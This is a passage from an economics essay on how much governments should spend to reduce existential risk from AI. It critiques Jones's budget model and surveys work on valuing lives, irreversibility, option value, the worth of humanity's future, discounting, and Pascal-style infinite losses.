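With the baseline values, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The budget rises to 23.2% if the initial risk is doubled and falls to 8.3% if the value of a life is halved. These figures give no weight to people not yet born. If the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, whose lives count twice as much because they are whole lives, the budget is 29.5%.

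Jones then runs 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The average budget is 8.1% of GDP. The budget is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

These numbers have had some influence. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP on AI safety, or more than $310 billion a year, and over 20% in some scenarios. Growiec and Prettner use a separate model in *The Economics of p(doom)* and also conclude that very large spending is justified, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

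### A decade of spending at the cost of a year

Jones's baseline budget is larger than the expected loss it is meant to reduce. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. In the model, a life saved ten years from now is worth about 122 years of GDP per person, so removing the entire 1% risk would be worth 1.22 years of GDP. The budget removes only a third of the risk, a benefit worth about 0.41 years of GDP. An optimal budget cannot exceed the expected loss, whatever the form of S.

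The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. If s is the share of GDP spent each year, Jones's reported baseline solves

e^(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)².

The 6.93 on the left is based on ten years of spending, but the 4.23 on the right is based on the benefit relative to the cost of only one year. If we count the cost of all ten years and ignore discounting within the decade, 4.23 becomes 0.423. The right side is then below 1 for every s, while the left side is always at least 1, so the best budget is zero. With the matching changes, the same equation also reproduces Jones's results for dangers that arrive in five or twenty years.

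A simpler check gives the same answer. In August 2025 slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At 122 years of GDP per life, that reduction is worth about 0.3 years of GDP, less than a third of what it costs.

| Case | Budget Jones reports, per year | Budget with every year's cost counted |
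|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |

Spending on AI safety becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged. If the risk is 5%, the median answer to one question in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. If the risk is 10%, the best budget is 15.8%.

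The assumption about how effective spending is matters at least as much. Jones supposes that halving the removable risk takes a full year of GDP, about $31 trillion for the US. That is much more pessimistic than the earlier worked example, where the first $10 billion halves the whole risk. If the risk stays at 1%, the best budget depends on what it costs to halve the removable part. The best budget is zero if halving costs more than about 42% of a year's GDP, and at least 1% of GDP a year if halving costs between roughly 2.5% and 34%. If halving costs less than that, the best budget falls below 1% again because reducing the risk takes less money.

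In this case, the budget stays below about 2.2% of GDP a year for any value of α, because it is capped at 37% of the removable expected loss. That loss is 0.61 years of GDP, and 37% of it, spread over ten years, is 2.2% a year. Jones's claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified may therefore be right for a 1% risk, but only if safety spending is several times more effective than his baseline assumes. Justifying a budget of 20% of GDP requires a much higher risk or a large weight on future people.

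Jones softened the language of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* in revision. In the January 2025 abstract, Jones called it "optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios. By March, Jones had changed this to say that such spending "can be justified" and had added a table showing how much risk remains in each case. The baseline figure of 15.8% is the same in both versions. The abstract of the published chapter (Jones, 2025) keeps the later wording and the 1% claim.

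Jones's August slides end with a smaller proposal of $100 billion a year, or $1 trillion over ten years, which he calls straightforward to justify. At his discounted value of about $6.8 million per life, the spending would pay for itself, counting only American lives, if it cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. That seems much easier to achieve, though Jones's own baseline for effectiveness implies a cut only about a quarter as large.

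### Whether extinction is the sum of everyone's deaths

The economist Judith Chevalier, who discussed Jones's work at a conference, agrees that society should invest much more but questions the price Jones puts on extinction. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she points out that Jones has to assume that losing everyone costs exactly as much as the sum of losing each person separately. She looks at asteroids to see whether governments act as if they believe this.

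By her rough estimate, the chance of an asteroid devastating the US is about 2.4 in a million per year, and US programs to find and deflect asteroids have halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk to each of 340 million people by 1.2 in 100,000, which avoids about 4,100 expected deaths. The programs cost around $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

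Low spending could mean that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier also considers that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on governments. In a 2023 survey, 60% of US adults wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority, which suggests that they do care. If budgets are low because voters struggle to judge the risk, they are weak evidence of what lives are worth. The calculation is also fragile, since she guessed the halving and assumed that each dollar achieved the same reduction.

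Her other objection is that every country benefits if one prevents an AI catastrophe, so each has a reason to let others pay. During the Covid-19 pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed home mostly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Also, if one country slows its AI development for safety, a rival may see an opportunity to speed up. Jones's representative person has no rivals, so the model gives a budget for the world acting together, not for any single government.

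Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also asks in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* whether human extinction equals the death of all individuals. Lashkari adds that some catastrophes, such as an extreme concentration of political power, might kill nobody. A price per death would value the loss from such catastrophes at zero.

He also doubts that safety spending is separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how quickly or in what way companies build AI, so part of their cost is the benefits they delay or prevent. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, claiming that drastically slowing AI is the only currently known way to deal with superintelligent AI. That claim ignores technical safety research, but if he were right, x would consist mostly of lost economic growth, which a research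 budget wouldn't show.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

The value of that lost growth depends on the utility function. Jones had studied it two years earlier in a model where society decides how long to run a risky AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10, and v(c) starts at 6.

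With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, v(c) equals 6 + ln c and reaches 10 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to 33%. With the bounded function used above, v(c) equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57%. Society then stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best never to start under either function.

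If AI would make consumption infinite, logarithmic utility implies that society should take any gamble short of certain extinction. Under the bounded function, society should accept a risk of at most 7.1%, because infinite consumption raises yearly utility only from 6 to 7, and growth without AI would eventually have achieved part of that gain. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 30%, because the bound on yearly utility doesn't cap the value of extra years of life.

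An upper limit on utility also keeps the utility lost through extinction finite, provided the lost future has a finite weight. The loss in money can still be unbounded. If consumption doubles, the utility of a year of life under the bounded function rises only from 6 to 6.5. The price of that year rises from 6 to 26 times today's yearly consumption, because people that rich would give up a great deal of money for a little more life. As consumption grows without limit, so does that price.

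### What governments should pay

Richard Posner, a US judge who wrote widely on law and economics, made an early case for pricing extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Like Jones, he used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid extinction. He also ran the calculation backward, dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the size of the loss to find the reduction in probability that would justify the spending. For the asteroid programs, $3 billion divided by 340 million lives at $7.5 million each is about 1 in 850,000. Chevalier's estimate of the reduction they achieved is ten times as large, so at that value per life the programs were worth about ten times what they cost.

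Posner's method is useful for AI because it doesn't require planners to estimate a probability first. They can calculate how much a program must reduce the risk to break even, then ask experts whether the reduction would be at least that large. This calculation still requires a finite price on extinction.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more detailed case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten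 years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

At $10 million per life, removing that risk would be worth $34 trillion to Americans, and reducing it by just 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion. These inputs are uncertain because Ord's figures are one person's judgment and the risk from AI may not be spread evenly over the century. But the benefit of a $100 billion program would exceed its cost even if the estimated benefit were thirty times too high.

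Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on the value of future generations, which they think would justify too much. A government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly important would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that. Counting only the living gives a large but finite budget. They claim that this approach would also reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the value of future generations.

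Their method and Jones's both put the same price on a 1% chance that everyone dies as on a certainty that 1% of people die, because the expected number of deaths is the same. Jones notes that many people instinctively regard extinction as worse. Chevalier's evidence from asteroids, taken at face value, suggests the opposite.

### Several catastrophes on one income

Shulman and Thornley add up three risks before pricing them. Pricing each risk separately and then adding up the budgets can give the wrong answer, as Martin and Pindyck (2015) show with a small example in *Averting Catastrophes*.

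In a simple example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Consumption today is 1, and the utility of consuming c is −1/c at both dates. If there were only one disaster, society would give up at most 33% of its consumption at both dates to prevent it. If the other disaster were still going to happen, society would give up as much as 40% to prevent the first, because people who expect to be poorer value the protection more. It would give up at most 60% to prevent both, which is less than twice the 40% it would give up to prevent one.

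Now suppose that preventing either disaster costs 35%. Preventing either one alone passes a cost-benefit test, since 35% is less than 40%. Total utility is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. The best policy is to prevent one disaster and accept the other, because paying for the first leaves society with less, and paying another 35% would then lower utility more than the second disaster would.

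Dealing with the worst disaster first and then considering the rest doesn't always work either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which preventing the first has by far the greatest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to prevent only the other two.

These disasters destroy consumption, not lives, and one of the results reverses for extinction. A person who may die in a nuclear war gains less from protection against AI, because they might not live to benefit from it. In Jones's framework, this lowers β. If other catastrophes have a 10% chance of killing everyone first, preventing an AI catastrophe is worth about 10% less. The limit on total spending applies in both cases.

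### A price for everyone alive

The worked example gave a failure a 10% chance and a cost of $1 trillion. Suppose the failure is extinction and each of the world's 8.2 billion people counts for $10 million. The loss is then $82,000 trillion, and the expected loss is $8,200 trillion. With S = v/(1 + 0.1z), the condition for the best budget becomes

820,000/(1 + 0.1z)² = 1,

so z* is about $9 trillion, or 0.1% of the expected loss. The remaining chance of extinction is about 1 in 9,000.

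The $10 million price is a US estimate. People in poorer countries can't pay as much to reduce their risks, and Chevalier reports that European estimates are about half as high. If each country's price is proportional to its output per person, the world total falls to roughly $13,500 trillion. Broome, in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, criticizes the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives by willingness to pay without adjusting for how much more a dollar matters to a poor person. Using one price for everybody avoids ranking lives by income, but the result is no longer an amount that people have shown they are willing to pay.

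| Price of a life | Total loss | Best budget, S = v/(1 + 0.1z) | Best budget, exponential S |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone | $82,000 trillion | $9.0 trillion | $136 billion |
| In proportion to output per person | $13,500 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $118 billion |
| $0.75 million, from asteroid spending | $6,150 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $110 billion |

The prices differ by a factor of 13, but the budgets in the third column differ by less than a factor of four, and those in the last column by about a quarter. Changing the form of S affects the budget far more than changing the price does. A planner should therefore prioritize better evidence on what safety spending achieves over better evidence on the price of extinction.

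All these budgets are affordable. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so $9 trillion is about 8% of it. But the expected loss of $8,200 trillion is about 71 years of world output.

The formula can produce an impossible budget if safety is expensive. If the first halving of the risk costs $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the best budget is $276 trillion, or 2.4 years of world output. A planner can't spend that much in the model's single period.

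The error comes from treating every dollar as equally valuable. The $10 million figure describes what people will pay for a small reduction in risk while keeping nearly all their income. For someone with the world's average income of about $14,000, it implies paying $100,000, or seven years' income, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

Utility corrects this. Let the world pay out of one year's output, let the utility of that year's consumption be −1/c, and keep the same price of life for very small risks. If s is the share of output spent, R² is the number of dollars by which the first dollar cuts the expected loss, and A is the number of times over that a full year's output would pay for the first halving, the best budget is

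s = (R − 1)/(R + A).

With expensive safety, R is 28.6 and A is 11.5, so the world should spend 69% of a year's output, or about $79 trillion. Spending that much leaves a 1.1% chance of extinction, compared with 0.35% under the budget the world couldn't afford. With cheap safety, the correction only lowers the budget from $9.0 trillion to $8.4 trillion, because people keep most of their income either way.

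As the price of a life rises, R grows without limit, but s never reaches 100%. The practical limit is lower still, because people also need money for food, and money can't immediately produce enough trained researchers to use tens of trillions of dollars well.

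## Irreversible harm and the value of the future

A price per life treats extinction as a very large number of deaths and leaves out its permanence. An irreversible harm need not be infinite, or even large, though some people take permanence as a reason to call the loss from extinction infinite.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the loss of a wisdom tooth as an example of an irreversible harm that calls for no special precautions. Even a very large harm, meanwhile, may be repairable. An AI failure that shut down a country's power grid could cost $1 trillion, but engineers could restart the grid. Sunstein adds that reversibility often depends on cost, since people can restore many damaged places if they spend enough.

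Permanent harm can also have a finite total cost. Suppose a failure does $10 billion of damage a year, and the planner discounts future costs at 3%, so each year's cost counts for about 3% less than the previous year's. Five years of damage then have a present value of about $46 billion, and permanent damage at the same rate has a present value of about $333 billion. Permanence makes L about seven times as large here, but the budgeting formula still works.

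Other effects of irreversibility don't fit into a single L. A failure may change what happens in later periods, and a planner who waits may learn something before taking an irreversible step.

### Models with more than one period

Gordon and Loeb's firm chooses a budget once. Several later versions of the model add time. Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, add up the net benefit over n periods:

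Σ ([v_i − S_i(z_i, v_i)]L_i − z_i).

Percia David and colleagues use this sum to study how a new technology, such as software that detects unusual behavior on a network, could lower the best budget. Each period has its own loss, and a failure in one period does not affect the next. If a failure could destroy the firm, a planner would have to multiply each later term by the chance that the firm had survived until then. The sum has no such factor, even though they recommend the model for critical infrastructure, where they say potential losses reach "unaffordable proportions".

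Krutilla and colleagues assume that attacks never stop. Their firm holds a stock of security, such as software and trained staff, that wears out over time. Holding a dollar of this stock for a year costs the discount rate plus the rate of wear. With a discount rate of 3% and wear of 10%, that is 13 cents, whereas in the original model it is in effect the whole dollar. In one of their examples, the lower cost raises the best stock of security from about 26% of a year's expected loss to about 149%, and the share of losses it prevents from 37% to 84%. The 37% cap still applies to the yearly cost of security, but the stock can be worth several years of expected losses. In their model, attacks cause damage forever but never end the firm, and Krutilla and colleagues leave irreversible consequences to future research.

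In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro and colleagues model a firm that adjusts its security spending in response to attacks, each of which temporarily makes another more likely. Their example firm expects about 60 attacks a year, and the best policy cuts its expected yearly loss from $395,000 to $142,000. For a firm that starts with little security, adjusting its spending is worth about 15% more than the best constant rate of spending. The losses vary in size, but only their average affects the budget, and the model requires that average to be finite. The model also counts the security left at the end of the year as a benefit, because the firm "does not cease to exist after the planning horizon".

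None of these three models includes a loss after which there are no further periods. If one did, L would include the immediate damage and the value of every later period that the failure prevents. That value depends on how likely the firm was to survive those periods anyway, because a firm that will probably fail next year loses less by failing this year.

### The value of waiting

Callegaro and colleagues cite two other versions of the model that treat the timing of security spending as an option. This idea has a longer history in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a redwood forest or preserve it. If nobody yet knows how much the forest is worth and logging would destroy it for good, it makes sense to give up some income to wait and find out. The economist Claude Henry made a similar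 argument in the same year.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, uses the term "quasi-option value" for the benefit of the information gained by delaying a decision. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and the planner can learn more while waiting.

For example, suppose a developer can deploy an AI system now or one period later. The system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it earns $100 billion in each of two periods. Otherwise it earns nothing and causes an irreversible loss of $1 trillion. If the developer waits, a test will show whether the system is safe.

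| Decision | Result if safe | Result if unsafe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | $200 billion | −$1,000 billion | $80 billion |
| Wait, then deploy without a test | $100 billion | −$1,000 billion | −$10 billion |
| Never deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait for the test, then deploy if safe | $100 billion | $0 | $90 billion |

A single expected-loss calculation favors deploying now, because the expected earnings of $180 billion exceed the expected loss of $100 billion. Without a test, a developer who waited would do best never to deploy, so deploying now looks $80 billion better than waiting. With the test, waiting is $10 billion better than deploying now. The quasi-option value is the $90 billion difference between the two comparisons. The developer should be willing to pay up to $10 billion for the test, on top of the income it loses by waiting.

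The result depends on what share of unsafe systems the test catches. If it catches only 80%, waiting is worth $70 billion and the developer should deploy now. If it catches 90%, waiting and deploying now are worth the same. For an infinite loss, the test would have to be perfect.

Irreversibility matters as much as the size of the possible loss. Suppose the developer could instead shut down an unsafe system after the first period and repair the damage for $50 billion. Deploying now would then be worth $175 billion, far more than waiting, and the developer would learn from experience whether the system was safe.

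Competition can also remove the value of waiting. Suppose the disaster can happen only once, and there is a probability ρ that a rival deploys a system with the same flaw while the developer waits. Waiting is then worth 90 − 100ρ billion dollars, so it is better than deploying now only if ρ is below 10%. The two could restore the full value of the test by agreeing to wait, but neither can secure that value alone.

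### Sunstein's two principles and their critics

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) bases a rule for governments on option value. Under this Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. A separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle recommends special precautions against worst cases. The distinction is useful for AI because a government might want to keep the ability to withdraw a system whose likely harms are modest, and might also want protection against a disaster even if it expects to learn nothing by waiting.

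Neither principle justifies unlimited spending. Sunstein writes that the right premium for avoiding irreversible harm depends on the details, and that precautions can be irreversible too. A government can't recover the money it spends on cleaner power plants, and replacing coal with nuclear power creates permanent risks. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility justify spending less on climate change. Delaying an AI system that would improve medical care could likewise lead to deaths. The two-period example counts such medical benefits as part of the income lost by waiting, but a planner who leaves them out will wait too often.

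Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling object in *Priceless* that it is hard to imagine a price for an irreversible loss. Sunstein answers that people do put prices on such losses, or at least on the risk of them. But he accepts that someone who mourns an extinct species doesn't value it the way they value money, and that no sum is equivalent to it. Sunstein says this makes the loss different in kind, but not infinitely valuable. A budget then lacks a price for the loss, and option value can't supply one, because the $90 billion in the example depends on the $1 trillion that the developer entered for the loss.

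The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a broader dispute over how to turn "better safe than sorry" into a usable rule. The case for such a rule comes partly from experience with hazards like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm that often came too late. That history supports acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show how much to spend.

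### The lives that extinction would prevent

Option value concerns what a planner might learn, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have followed. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Survivors of the first could rebuild over several centuries. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, although it would kill only slightly more people, because it would also prevent all later generations.

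In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, 10¹⁶ more people could live on it. His figures for a civilization that spreads through space are far larger. Using only the Earth-bound figure, he calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

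At $10 million per life, 10¹⁶ lives are worth $10²³, which is more than a million times the value of everyone now alive, but L is still finite. In the worked example, with a 10% chance of failure and S = v/(1 + 0.1z), the best budget is about $10,000 trillion, or 87 years of world output. If S is exponential instead, the best budget is only $276 billion, so even a vast future doesn't justify a huge budget if safety is cheap enough.

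The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of the loss itself. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model by Toby Ord in which the risk of extinction is r in every century and each century that humanity survives is equally valuable. Let the value of one century be 1. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

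(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

This is 4 centuries if r is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. It is finite for any r above zero, even though the model sets no limit on how long humanity could last.

Now suppose a policy removes all of this century's risk but leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity is certain to survive this century, so every term loses one factor of 1 − r, and the expected value becomes

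1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r.

The policy is worth the difference between the two:

1/r − (1 − r)/r = 1.

Removing this century's risk is therefore worth exactly one century, whatever r is. A higher r makes the disaster that the policy prevents more likely, but it also shortens the future humanity could expect afterward, and the two effects cancel. A policy that removes a share f of this century's risk is worth f centuries.

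This gives the budgeting formula a finite expected loss. The loss from extinction this century is L = 1/r and its probability is v = r, so vL is always 1. If the world's population stays at 8.2 billion and people live 82 years on average, a century contains 10 billion lives, worth $100,000 trillion at $10 million each. The best budget is about $31.6 trillion with the first form of S and $161 billion with the exponential form, whatever the initial risk. Counting only people now alive, and assuming a 10% risk, the two functions gave budgets of $9.0 trillion and $136 billion.

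Thorstad's result also implies that the same cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher, which weakens the common view that a higher risk makes each bit of safety more valuable. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01/r centuries, which is 0.05 centuries if the risk per century, r, is 20% and 0.5 if it is 2%. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a one-point cut is worth L/100 at any level of risk, because the loss L doesn't depend on the vulnerability v.

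A *Summary* of Thorstad's later article *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains a related problem with Bostrom's calculation. The calculation assumes a reduction in the total risk over the whole future, not the risk in one century. If a policy raises humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by a millionth of a percentage point, the resulting chance must be at least that high. The average risk over those ten million centuries must then be below about two in a million per century. Someone who expects a 20% risk every century can't consistently use Bostrom's figure.

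### When the future could still be infinite

Thorstad's result depends on what happens in later centuries. If population or welfare grows so that each century is worth more than the last, saving the future is worth more. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value. The hundredth century is worth 100 times the first under linear growth and 10,000 times under quadratic growth.

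| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

If each century is worth a times the one before, the expected value is infinite whenever a(1 − r) is at least 1. With a 20% risk, growth of 25% per century, or only about 0.22% a year, is enough. *High risk, low reward* rejects such endless growth as implausible. At 2.1% a year, income per person would exceed $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries, and a person with a million times more money isn't a million times better off. This is a good reason to doubt that value can grow exponentially forever, but the finite result then needs an assumption about growth as well as risk.

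A policy could also lower the risk in every future century. If the risk per century is r, permanently cutting it by a share f is worth f/((1 − f)r) centuries. With a 20% risk, a permanent cut of one tenth is worth about 0.56 centuries and a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth 45. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to policies whose effects last for different lengths of time.

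The most important reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be passing through a temporary "time of perils". Suppose the risk is r this century and q in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the total value, including this century, is 1 + (1 − q)/q = 1/q. Without the policy, it survives with probability 1 − r. Removing this century's risk is therefore worth

1/q − (1 − r)/q = r/q.

If q equals r, removing the first century's risk is worth one century, as before. If r is 20% and q, the later risk, is 0.1%, it is worth 200 centuries. The value grows without limit as q approaches zero. The next table shows this value in centuries, with the risk kept at 20% during the dangerous period.

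| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 269 |

A longer dangerous period lowers the value of reducing the first century's risk, because humanity still has to survive the rest of the period. Thorstad writes that cutting that risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries when the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%. But his formula gives 16 centuries, since 160 is the value of removing the first century's risk entirely.

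Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. If new technology is what makes the present dangerous, later technology could be more dangerous still. He considers three reasons for optimism:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad replies that even uniting all countries would increase the incentive to reduce risk by a factor of no more than about twenty, since several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people.
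- Richer societies may buy more safety. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people with plenty to consume gain little from consuming more and have more to lose, so they spend enough on safety to drive the risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the model blames consumption for the risk, when most people worried about extinction blame technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount, although each country would rather let others pay.
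- Settling other planets may protect against local disasters. This helps against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risks overall. A hostile AI or an engineered disease might reach the other planets too.

These replies show that a large fall in risk is uncertain, but even a small chance of one can greatly increase the value of removing this century's risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk drops from 20% to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9 centuries. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This could make safe AI more valuable, though such control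 would bring its own dangers.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that the constant risk may be lower than he supposes. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng suggested was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the expected future is 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. A constant yearly risk of about 0.018% would give the same figure. The longer expected future makes a one-percentage-point cut in risk more valuable, but removing the whole century's risk is still worth one century under either estimate.

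The critique also points out that many catastrophes would leave survivors. A nuclear war might destroy civilization without killing everyone, and humanity might then survive for a very long time. Such a war should count toward r only if it permanently ends most of the future's value.

Uncertainty about the later risk can bring back an infinite average even if the true risk is above zero. Suppose a planner thinks q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1%. The chance that 1/q exceeds x centuries is then 100/x for any x above 100. This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, so its average is infinite. If the planner caps 1/q at a billion years, the average is about 1,250 centuries, and removing a 20% risk this century would be worth about 250 centuries. As with cyber losses, this value depends on where the planner sets the cap.

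### Discounting the future

Discounting makes distant centuries count for less. If each century has a weight of d relative to the one before, the value of removing this century's risk becomes r/(1 − d(1 − q)). The table uses a 20% risk this century and again measures the value in centuries.

| Yearly discount rate | Risk stays at 20% | Risk falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 0.96 | 18 |
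| 0.1% | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

At a discount rate of 1% a year or more, the time of perils hardly matters, because the planner gives little weight to anything after this century. Discounting also keeps the value of removing this century's risk finite when the later risk is zero. At 0.1% a year, that value is about 2.1 centuries.

Choosing a discount rate for that purpose is hard to justify. As Krutilla and colleagues note, US guidance from 2003 recommends rates of 3% and 7% for evaluating regulations. At 7%, a dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about a ninth of a cent today. Part of the case for such rates is that money invested today earns a return and that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Neither reason implies that their lives matter less. Many philosophers reject pure time preference, the view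 that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later.

*High risk, low reward* offers an alternative that avoids pure time preference. A planner can give less weight to distant centuries because humanity may not survive to see them. A constant risk of 20% per century has the same effect as discounting at about 0.22% a year. But this approach gives the distant future little weight only if the risk stays high.

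*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that when nobody knows what future people will want, the value of preserving a natural asset for them can, under certain conditions, be equivalent to a lower discount rate. A planner who adds an option value and also lowers the discount rate for the same reason would count that benefit twice.

With discounting, growth and a constant later risk together, the value of the future is finite only if

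a · d · (1 − q) < 1.

If the planner doesn't discount and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the loss from extinction is infinite when value grows steadily by slightly more than 0.1% per century. If the planner discounts at 1% a year, value would have to grow by about 1% a year forever for the loss to be infinite. The choice of discount rate can therefore determine whether the formula gives any budget.

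## Infinite stakes and tiny probabilities in decision theory

Nicolaus Bernoulli devised the St. Petersburg game in the 18th century. It is named after the St. Petersburg Academy, in whose proceedings Daniel Bernoulli published the problem in 1738. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on the nth toss. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average winnings, and the average is infinite. A player who cares only about average winnings should therefore pay any price to play. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25.

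The chance of winning x dollars or more is about 2/x, so the winnings have the same kind of tail as a Pareto loss with an index of 1. A limit on the payout works like a cap on the loss. If the casino can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the average payout is $41. If it can pay a thousand times more, the average rises only to $51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that rationality would be unappealing if it required selling everything to play once. Several rules for handling infinite losses require something similar of a safety planner.

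### Pascal's wager and infinite losses

In the St. Petersburg game every prize is finite. Pascal's wager puts the infinity in a single outcome. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who thinks God might exist should try to believe. If p is the chance that God exists and salvation is infinitely good, trying to believe has an expected value of

p · ∞ + (1 − p)f = ∞,

where f is the finite value of a religious life if God does not exist. Not trying seems to have only a finite expected value. The size of p makes no difference as long as it is above zero.

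Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants all of Pascal's premises and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Pascal's argument is meant to work for any positive probability p that God exists, because infinity times a positive number is still infinity. For the same reason, tossing a coin and trying to believe only if it lands heads has the same expected value as trying to believe outright. So does trying only after winning the lottery, or going out for a beer, because there is always some chance of coming to believe later. Every action then has an infinite expected value, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

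For the same arithmetical reason, the budgeting formula couldn't rank a $10 billion program against a $90 billion one when the loss was infinite. In Pascal's wager, not trying to believe seems to have a finite expected value until Hájek counts the chance of a later conversion. The safety planner has the problem from the start, even without a coin flip, because every budget leaves some chance of disaster and therefore an infinite expected loss.

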